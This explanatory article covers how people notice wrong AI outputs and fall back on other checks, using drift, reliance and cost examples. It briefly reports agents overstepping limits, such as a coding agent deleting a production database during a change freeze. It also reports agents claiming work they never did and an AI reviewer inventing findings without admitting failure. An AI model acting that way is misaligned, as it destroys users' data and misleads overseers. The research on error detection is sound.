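# How people detect wrong AI outputs and fall back on human judgement or other systems

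## Wrong AI outputs and the steps from noticing to fallback

AI systems produce predictions, texts, recommendations and actions from statistical patterns in data, and some of these outputs are wrong. For example, a forecast may be inaccurate, a summary may contain an invented fact, or a program may delete the wrong file. People who use such systems at work need ways to notice errors and a fallback, which is the person, method or system that takes over when they stop relying on the AI. Researchers studied similar problems in aviation and nuclear power for decades before machine learning spread. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, advises designers to treat every model as an unreliable component that will err at unknown times and for unknown reasons.

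### Operators, advisers and agents

An operator is a person who uses or supervises an AI system at work and can accept, reject or act on its output. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), supervision usually falls either to subject-matter experts, who can tell whether an answer is right, or to people trained to recognise how AI systems tend to fail. One person often does several jobs at once. For example, a radiologist may use a diagnostic program, correct its mistakes and report them to the people who maintain it.

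When an AI tool only advises, its forecast or draft changes nothing else until the operator acts on it, whereas an AI agent takes that step itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts toward a goal the user has set.

The software on a driverless train can have different degrees of control. It can open and close the doors on its own, warn a human operator of a possible obstacle and request confirmation before departure, or only highlight passengers near the doors in a camera feed. Engineers choose among these arrangements when they install the system. Wang and colleagues conclude from 695 documented incidents that this choice, as well as the model, determines what a person can see, stop or undo when something goes wrong.

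### Five kinds of error

A false statement is an output that contradicts the facts. In the United, States, lawyers once filed a court brief that cited six cases invented by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as evidence that even skilled professionals accept wrong text when it sounds plausible.

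An omission leaves out something the output should contain. If a program that scans CT images of the head for bleeding misses a small haemorrhage, the radiologist sees an image without marks, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to look again. Users may also forgive omissions more easily. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports Daronnat's finding that errors of inaction harm trust less than errors of commission.

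A correlation error is a wrong output that occurs because the model relies on a statistical pattern that is spurious or no longer holds. For instance, some models for diagnosing pneumonia relied on features that identified the hospital instead of features of the disease.

An output can also be right in general but wrong for a particular case. Suppose a chatbot gives the usual adult dose of a drug for a patient whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly. The dose is wrong because the model did not have, or did not use, a fact that the nurse at the bedside may well know.

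A wrong action changes something outside the conversation. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards.

These kinds overlap, since "correlation error" names a cause and the other terms describe what the operator gets, so the missed haemorrhage could also be a correlation error. Agents also combine wrong actions with false statements about them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,623 failures from Reddit posts by users of AI agents, and in about a tenth of them the agent had reported work it never did. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether users noticed failures, but the answers suggest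 that serious errors will not always be conspicuous.

### Spurious patterns and drift

Machine learning finds patterns in past data that predict an outcome, but it generally cannot separate the patterns that reflect a cause from those that don't. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious when it connects the outcome to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model that relies on the background is right most of the time but misclassifies a landbird beside a lake.

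That correlation exists in nature. Other correlations come from how people collect data. For example, if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label in that collection but nowhere else. Models learn shortcuts because training specifies the answers but not the reasons for them, and because a background may be easier to learn, or less noisy, than the shape of a beak.

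Other patterns hold when the model learns them but stop holding later. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcome, that makes a model less accurate. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) formally defines drift between times t and u as a change in the joint probability of the inputs X and the outcome Y, so that P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y). The change may be in the inputs, in the outcome that goes with a given input, or in both. A change in what a given reading means directly affects a fault detector.

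In an invented example, a waterworks runs forty pumps and uses a maintenance model that has learned from past records that strong vibration precedes pump failure. The model issues an alert when vibration rises above 7 millimetres per second. In a normal month there are three alerts, and two of the three pumps would fail within weeks without repair. The plant then starts to fit bearings from a new supplier. The bearings work well but vibrate more, so a healthy pump now crosses the threshold under full load. By autumn there are twelve alerts a month, of which two still concern failing pumps. The chance that an alert is right has fallen from two in three to one in six, although the model, the sensors and the threshold have not changed.

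One false alert reports that pump 14 is vibrating at 7.6 millimetres per second and is likely to fail. The reading is accurate, and strong vibration has preceded failures for years, for reasons any engineer can explain. The alert looks the same as a correct one from the previous spring, and if three shifts share the twelve alerts equally, each sees only four a month. Acting on the alert makes the error even harder to notice. After a mechanic services the pump, it keeps running, and the log seems to record an averted failure because nobody finds out whether the pump would have failed without the service. The bearing's temperature, metal particles in the oil or the date of the last bearing change might help show whether the alert is wrong, but a second vibration sensor would only give the same reading.

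*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) reports a very similar case, using data from 45 motors on fifteen ships. A model predicts how hot a motor should be, and an alarm goes off when the actual temperature exceeds the prediction by enough for long enough. On several ships, the gap between actual and predicted temperature, which should centre on zero, suddenly shifted because maintenance work had changed how the motors cooled. In one series it settled at around minus 7.

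Tveten and Stakkeland distinguish two consequences of such a shift. If motors run hotter than the model predicts, false alarms increase. If they run cooler, an overheating motor has to heat up more before the alarm goes off, an effect they call "blinding". An offset of minus 7 causes blinding. Quieter bearings would have the same effect at the waterworks. A failing pump might reach only 6.5 and trigger no alert, so the correlation error would be an omission.

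Updating the model after every change does not solve the problem. Martinez and colleagues list recalibrated sensors, new components and wear among the reasons a turbine's readings change. A new component requires a new baseline, but the detector should report wear, and their effects can be hard to tell apart in the data.

### From the first sign to repair

When people handle an AI error well, seven steps follow: a sign of the error appears, and someone suspects the output, checks it, judges it, overrides it or suspends the system, uses a fallback, and repairs the damage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It also names conditions that overseers need to monitor and intervene, which help identify where the sequence fails.

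At the waterworks, the sign of a wrong output might be three pumps in a row with clean bearings. The people who could use this sign may not see it. Gaube and colleagues warn that cues can be hidden, late or scattered across systems, and here the alerts may be in one program and the bearing records in another. Someone who does see the clean bearings will suspect the model only if they take them as evidence about it, and a mechanic may attribute them to good luck. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it or to stop looking for such evidence, also makes suspicion less likely.

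Checking, or verification, means comparing the output with evidence other than the output itself. It fails when no such evidence exists, when nobody has time to get it, or when the evidence has the same flaw as the output, as it would with the second vibration sensor. Even a good check can lead to a bad judgement. An operator who finds one healthy pump may conclude that the whole model is worthless, or that the error is isolated when it is one of ten.

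A person can override an AI system by rejecting one output while keeping the system in use, or suspend it for some or all cases until stated conditions are met. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist overrides a wrong reading of one scan, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. Either step can fail because the person lacks the authority, skill or will to act, or because the consequences of stopping at that moment would be too serious. If an operator overrides every false alert without telling anyone, the error remains for the next shift.

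Then the fallback has to work. The waterworks could go back to inspecting its pumps on a fixed schedule if it still has the mechanics and someone remembers the procedure. Many chatbot users first try to fix the exchange. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, reports that users actively tried to deal with the trouble in 78.7% of conversations with friction and restarted within the same thread in 0.8%. Clearing up an ambiguity led to a productive outcome in 67.1% of cases. The analysis doesn't count people who closed the chat and did the work another way, so it can't show how often users abandon the system.

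Repair deals with what the error has already caused, such as needless orders for parts or a failing pump left unrepaired while mechanics opened healthy ones. It depends on a record of which decisions used the wrong outputs, and on whether anyone can reverse their effects. A user can reset a smart thermostat, but a death in a train collision is permanent. With agents, the order of steps may also change, because the damage can be the first sign of an error.

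An outage is easier to notice than a wrong output because the service stops and no output arrives. Software can often detect an outage and switch over automatically. For example, an email program carries on without its suggested replies, and a train that loses its laser sensor slows down and relies on cameras. A wrong output arrives on time and in the usual format. *Planning for Mistakes* observes that catching it directly is hard, because anyone who could do so reliably might not need the model's prediction. People can therefore go straight to the fallback in an outage, but they have to suspect, check and judge a wrong output first. A spare copy of the model keeps the service running after a crash but doesn't help with wrong outputs, because it makes the same mistakes as the original.

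### Overreliance and underreliance

An output is correct or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. This gives four possibilities.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley called them misuse and disuse in 1997. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance and underreliance describe behaviour, which is separate from trust. An engineer who distrusts the model but follows its wrong output because the shift is short-staffed still overrelies. A monitoring tool's silence is also an output, so someone who assumes a pump is healthy because there was no alert has accepted that output.

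Suppose an operator at the waterworks accepts every alert. Before the new bearings, she relied on alerts appropriately twice a month and overrelied once. Afterwards, she still relies appropriately twice a month but overrelies ten times, though her behaviour hasn't changed. A colleague who rejects every alert avoids all ten errors but underrelies twice, and neither of them is distinguishing good alerts from bad ones.

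The table is limited as a measure of skill because it cannot separate people who recognised correct advice from people who already held the same view. Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used this simple scheme. Many experimenters therefore ask for the person's own decision first, then show the advice and record the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Only disagreements are informative, because they show whether a person who was right keeps her answer despite wrong advice, and whether a person who was wrong accepts correct advice. Text from language models is harder to classify because one answer can be partly correct, so a reader who accepts nine true claims and one false one belongs in two cells of the table.

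Rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious failure for ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the existing standard of care. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. This reasoning holds only where the fallback is decent. If staff at the waterworks reject one of the two correct alerts, they leave a pump to break down, and there may be no other way to catch the fault if the plant dropped its scheduled inspections when it bought the model.

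## How users come to suspect and check an output

To reject a wrong output, an operator needs a reason to doubt it and then evidence that can settle whether it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance.

### Signs of error

Users notice many errors because the output conflicts with something they already know. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. A chatbot had advised one student to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the animals. A newcomer without a biologist's knowledge might have followed the advice. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed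 27 people in small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. One, a power-sector trainer, warned against using AI outside one's own field because "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

An output may contradict itself, for example when the total in a summary differs from the total in the table below it. Spotting this takes attention but no outside knowledge. Successive answers can also contradict each other. A legal professional in Kenya challenged a chatbot's answer, received a different version, and was left asking which to believe.

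A third sign that an output may be wrong is a cited source that does not exist. A sales manager told Abdulhamid and colleagues that the links in chatbot answers kept leading to error pages. The manager still thought the answers were right, and they could have been, since a dead link shows only that the evidence is missing. A source can also be real but not support the answer, and users won't notice unless they open it.

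Users may suspect an error when two tools give different answers. A financial consultant in the same interviews gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the results. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Finally, users may suspect an output because a later outcome does not fit. One of the graduate students used ChatGPT to write statistical code and found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The code contained an invented function that generated the results the student was hoping for. The student had accepted the code and noticed the problem only because the graph never changed. With forecasts, the outcome is often the only decisive sign of an error, and acting on the forecast can hide that outcome, as happened when mechanics serviced healthy pumps at the waterworks.

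Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from chatbots. Among those who had encountered them, 58% named poor content as the main sign and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Fourteen percent of users could not tell whether they had ever received a false answer. Some seem to have learned of the problem from the example in the questionnaire, including one who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered about all the summaries. People can only describe the errors they noticed, so lists of telltale signs probably overrepresent obvious errors.

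Users may also suspect an output because of the type of content it contains, regardless of how it looks. For example, a user may check every citation, dose or contract clause because she knows that chatbots often get these wrong or that mistakes in them have serious consequences. Blanchard and colleagues call this category-based scepticism. It could catch errors in answers that look right, but none of the experiments in their review compared one type of content with another, so nobody has yet shown how much it helps.

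General warnings do little. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. More specific information seems to work better. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they make checking easier. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers.

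### What people say about their own checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked in an open question whether respondents checked generative AI output, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine, and 11% said they checked when a result seemed suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew.

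The last two figures reflect only what respondents chose to mention. A respondent who wrote only "yes, always" may also compare sources, so 25% is not an estimate of how many Americans compare sources.

People who did not check gave both sensible and poor reasons. Some used AI only for entertainment. Others said checking would cancel out the time they had saved, or that the tool must be right because it has access to the whole internet. One respondent had checked at first and stopped after a run of good answers. Stopping was reasonable if the checks were good enough to find errors, but someone whose checks miss most errors will also see a run of seemingly good answers.

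People who check only the outputs that look suspicious miss the errors that look normal. Suppose an office gets 100 answers a month from a chatbot and ten are wrong. Four of the ten look odd, and the other six read just like the correct ones. An operator who looks up every odd answer, and makes no mistakes in doing so, finds four errors. Her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that she identifies as wrong, is 40%. Checking the odd answers more carefully cannot raise it, because she doesn't check the other six. Unless something goes wrong later, she learns only of errors that looked odd, so her experience seems to confirm that errors look odd.

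Kelley and colleagues similarly warn about people who wait for a suspicious result. The false alerts at the waterworks are an obvious example.

Surveys report different rates of checking. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The same paper cites a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. These results are partly compatible, because someone who checks a client report but trusts a summary could truthfully be counted in both the 51% and the 66%.

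People's accounts of how they check AI outputs may not match what they do. Some respondents in the German and Swiss survey said they verified everything, then mentioned relying on AI summaries without question. "Checking" can also mean anything from opening a statute to rereading the answer. The main limitation of self-reports is that people can't report errors they missed. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether people catch errors either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They recommend recording behaviour instead, such as whether users open a source or revise an answer. One team recorded the behaviour of 77 participants and found that those who relied most heavily on wrong output often pasted whole paragraphs and sometimes hesitated over a false statement before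 accepting it.

### Checking at work

Interviews show little about how common a practice is, but more about what it involves. Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students, of whom 31 said they checked answers against something other than a language model, 12 said they compared several models, and 32 said they reworded their prompts when an answer was unsatisfactory. Rewording may produce a better answer, but it is not verification, because the new answer comes with no more evidence than the old one.

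People in the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses often checked outputs by switching tools. In the interviews, held between July and October 2023, one participant said ChatGPT's information ended around September 2021 and used Bing Chat or Google for anything more recent. The power-sector trainer put questions to several AI systems, kept what their answers had in common and used personal judgement for the rest. Others used AI for drafting but not for facts. The head of a creative writing company did all research on Google, and another participant took statistics only from industry websites.

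A worker who checks a chatbot's answer against an industry website gets evidence that is independent of the chatbot, whereas a second chatbot's answer may come from much the same training data.

The most organised check in these interviews was at a law firm, and it did not depend on a lawyer finding an answer suspicious. A partner there told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and then go back to statutes and parliamentary reports. A librarian checked the legislation against the official gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed it.

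A report by Deloitte Australia shows what can happen when no one makes such a check. In 2025, the firm reviewed a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients. The federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the review for about 440,000 Australian dollars. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the book did not exist. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

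The original listed 141 references. At two minutes each, one person with a library catalogue and no legal training could have looked them all up in under five hours. But the references looked normal, and Rudge became suspicious because he happened to know the professor's work. Anyone without that knowledge would have had to check the references without a reason to doubt them.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases with AI-generated falsehoods by May 2026. Courts have treated invented citations as professional failures to check sources, which is fair because lawyers have long been able to look up cases. The law firm in Kenya had no better tools than Deloitte, but it had assigned someone to verify the output.

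### What different checks can find

Reading the primary source is the best way to check a claim about what a law, a contract or a paper contains. It takes longer than a search, and it doesn't help with predictions, such as a forecast of next month's pump failures, because no document records the outcome yet.

Some of the best evidence on the value of reading cited sources comes from AI reviewers of scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of thirty recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to download and read the cited papers. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other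 system found more than 26.7%. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did.

In machine learning the advantage disappeared, apparently because the models could recognise many false citations from what they had already learned of that literature. Skepthical also missed many citation errors because it never selected the relevant claims for checking.

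Redoing the calculation independently is a good way to check numbers. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone. With the same instructions, it found 91.1% when it ran inside Claude Code and could write scripts to redo the arithmetic. With a one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found 42.2%. The inputs have to be checked independently too. If a chatbot misreads $1,090 on an invoice as $1,900, adding up its figures again will confirm the wrong total.

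A colleague can supply information that is in neither the output nor the documents. At the waterworks, the mechanic who fitted the new bearings could explain the vibration in a minute. But a colleague who reads the AI's answer first may find it as convincing as the user did, or may ask the same chatbot. Asking for the colleague's own view before showing the answer is safer. The surveys and interviews described here did not measure how many errors colleagues caught.

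Asking the same model again is the easiest check, but current evidence suggests it is a weak one. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce thirty pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in several ways. A review in a new session, without the earlier conversation, found 27.1% of the errors. A second review in the original session found 22.7% and raised more false alarms, while a single review there found 28.3%. On a score combining errors found and false alarms, the new session did clearly better than the second review but not clearly better than the single review.

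Song's study is small, and its two main conditions also differed in the language of the review. Song narrowed the claims of an earlier version after excluding one set of results whose origin could not be confirmed. Based on the remaining results, a new session is probably better for asking the same model a second time, but more than 70% of the errors will go undetected either way.

A second model may do much better or much worse. For some of the reviewers in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the table gives the share of all planted errors that each one found.

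| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
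| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Given the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Newer models will score differently, but a user who knows only that another AI checked an output still cannot tell whether the check finds most errors or hardly any. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors, so a model can evidently write what looks like a review without catching mistakes.

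Detailed instructions in the prompt raised Gemini's result in astrophysics from 11.9% to 37.3%. However, a shorter list of things to look for made the three models raise more false alarms in astrophysics, where between 17% and 27% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were not real. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Of those the leading systems raised, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

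Language models did most of the scoring behind these figures, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. The errors were also planted, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. A 2025 benchmark used 83 published papers with real errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, and no model tested at the time found more than 21.1% of the errors.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) cite that benchmark in *When Auditors Fabricate* and report a more alarming failure. They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in academic papers. It found 3 of 6 errors when it received one paper at a time, and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In a further 48 papers, it found 4 of 144. For these papers it listed absurd phrases that were not in the text, such as "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers and explanations, and did not report any difficulty.

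Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger batches, but size is unlikely to be the whole reason. The 48 papers were submitted in batches of eight, and one of the earlier batches had contained seven. The model received web links instead of the text, so it may have failed to open the files, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Either way, a user would get a fluent list of findings from a check that had not really happened. A text search for each quoted phrase would have exposed the problem within minutes.

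In the trials where the model worked, it found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations". The samples are too small to prove much, but the results fit those of Zubeldia and colleagues, whose reviewers generally found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. So AI reviewers, like people, tend to miss errors that look plausible.

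### When two models make the same mistake

Comparing two models helps only where they make different mistakes. Suppose each model gives a wrong answer in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% of cases. If the second model instead fails on half of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5% of cases. Five times as many errors then get past the comparison, even though each model is as accurate as before.

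It helps to count cases. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so that two wrong answers always agree.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The models with shared errors disagree less often than those with independent errors, 100 times instead of 180. This makes them look more dependable to a user, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Agreement reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2% when errors are independent, but only to 5.6% when they are shared.

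Models tend to make the same errors when they are trained on the same data or given the same faulty document or misleading prompt. Tools with different names can also run on models from the same company. The power-sector trainer in Nigeria compared ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Chat, but Bing Chat ran on a model from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. If those two agreed, that was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tools. At the waterworks, a second model trained on the same maintenance records would probably issue the same false alerts.

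Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much AI reviewers overlap in the planted errors they catch, using a correlation coefficient that is 0 if two reviewers overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 if they catch exactly the same errors. Across pairs of reviewers in astrophysics, the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, which includes the 0.44 in the shared-error example above. Reviewers with the same detailed instructions tended to catch similar errors even when only one of them could use tools.

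Skepthical missed 29% of the errors, and Claude Code with detailed instructions missed 39%. Their misses had a correlation of 0.27, which implies that both would miss about 17% of all errors, compared with about 11% if their misses were independent. On numerical errors, Skepthical missed 20% and Claude Code missed 9%. The correlation there was only about 0.04, so both would miss around 2%.

A second reviewer is most useful when it works differently from the first model, for instance by running a calculation or opening the sources, and less useful when it is another general model with the same prompt. Its value depends on how often it is right when the first model is wrong. Users can't infer this from its overall accuracy and can learn it only by testing both on questions with known answers.

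### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, h the chance that the check exposes the error if there is one, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and c the cost of the check. The check pays, on average, when

p × h × L > c.

Suppose a clerk uses a chatbot to extract payment terms from contracts, and one answer in twenty is wrong. Each undetected error costs the company $400, and checking an answer takes $10 worth of the clerk's time. If the check exposes 60% of errors, it saves an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12 per answer, so it is worth doing. At 40%, the expected saving is only $8, which is less than the check costs. The check breaks even when it exposes half of the errors.

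The clerk spends $1,000 checking 100 contracts, and five of the answers are wrong. The better check catches three of them and saves $1,200. The weaker one catches two and saves $800, so the company loses $200 on it. A manager who hears only about those two catches may well think the weaker check is working.

False alarms add to the cost. Suppose the better check also raises doubts about 15% of correct answers, and each doubt costs $20 to resolve. That adds 0.95 × 0.15 × $20 = $2.85 per contract. The total cost rises to $12.85 per contract, which is more than the $12 benefit, so the check is no longer worthwhile.

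The rule also shows that a second model is less useful when it shares the first one's errors. If it fails on half of them, h can be at most 0.5, whereas with independent errors and a 10% error rate h could be 0.9. But AI reviews are cheap. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, a single model's review cost about 50 cents per paper on average. At that price, even a mediocre check can be worthwhile if sorting true findings from false ones doesn't take someone too long.

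Odd-looking answers have a higher p, so it makes sense to check them first. If 30% of them are wrong, even the weaker check has an expected benefit of 0.30 × 0.4 × $400 = $48. But L matters as much as p. Suppose only 3% of the normal-looking answers are wrong. At a loss of $400, the better check is then worth $7.20, which is less than it costs, but if an error would cost $4,000, the check is worth $72. So the clerk should skip the check on a routine contract that looks fine, but check an important one however good it looks. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described much the same rule, saying they were more likely to check an answer the greater the possible damage, the less they knew about the subject and the less logical the answer seemed.

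In practice, the error rate p is the hardest number to know. A user who counts only the errors she caught will underestimate it, and if she misses most errors, she may conclude that checking is pointless. To estimate p properly, someone has to thoroughly check a sample of outputs, including those that look fine.

The person who decides whether to check an output may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. A consultant who doesn't check the references saves an afternoon, but the client may have to withdraw a report. The consultant's own loss is small unless the contract, the employer or a court makes it larger. Several respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they checked because they were responsible for the result or did not want to look stupid in front of others, which suggests that accountability affects whether people check.

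The rule compares checking with not checking, but a user can also do the task without AI. If an AI draft saves $8 of work and needs a $10 check, the tool isn't worth using for that task. Twenty-two of the 36 graduate students had stopped using language models for certain tasks. One had given up asking them to find research papers, because weeding out the invented ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

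## How often people catch wrong outputs

Experimenters can measure how many wrong outputs people miss by showing them outputs already known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they reject. Surveys and interviews about checking don't measure this.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong outputs that a person catches, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of correct outputs that the person flags as wrong. Each rate means little without the other, because someone who rejects every output has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

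Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, combines the two rates into a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal distribution, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every output raises some doubt, that wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, and that a person rejects an output when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average doubt about wrong outputs and the average doubt about correct ones. When d′ is 0, the person can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

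Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. An operator who rejects 60% of wrong outputs (H = 0.6) and 10% of correct ones (F = 0.1) catches 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and misses 20. She also rejects 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so only 30 of her 125 rejections (24%) are right. Her sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53.

She doubts only one correct output in ten, but most of her rejections are mistaken because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. She can change her threshold without getting any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. d′, which measures that ability, is 1.53 in all three rows of this table.

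| Doubt needed to reject | H | F | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs rejected, of 950 | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| Some | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| A little | 0.80 | 0.24 | 40 | 232 | 15% |

If a training course moved the operator from the middle row to the bottom row, a manager who counted only the errors the operator caught would call it a success, but the operator would be rejecting more outputs, both correct and wrong. A course that raised her hit rate to 0.8 and left her false-alarm rate at 0.1 would raise d′ to 2.12.

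Few experimenters report d′, but many report how often people gave the right answer when the AI was wrong. In a yes-or-no task this is the hit rate (H), because rejecting the AI's wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more than two possible answers, people can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one, so H is at least as high as this figure.

### Medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

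| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was correct | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong category for about 20% of the cases where the suggestion was correct, so they must have rejected those suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the right category about 20% of the time. They may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions than that, since some may have replaced one wrong category with another, but the figures don't show that they could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists rejected 18% of correct suggestions and at least 45.5% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.8.

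The table compares wrong advice with correct advice and has no column for radiologists working alone, so part of the gap could come from correct suggestions helping them.

Experience also protected readers from the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the result for very experienced readers may not hold in a larger group.

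AI also misleads people when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The experiment was small and included unusually many AI errors.

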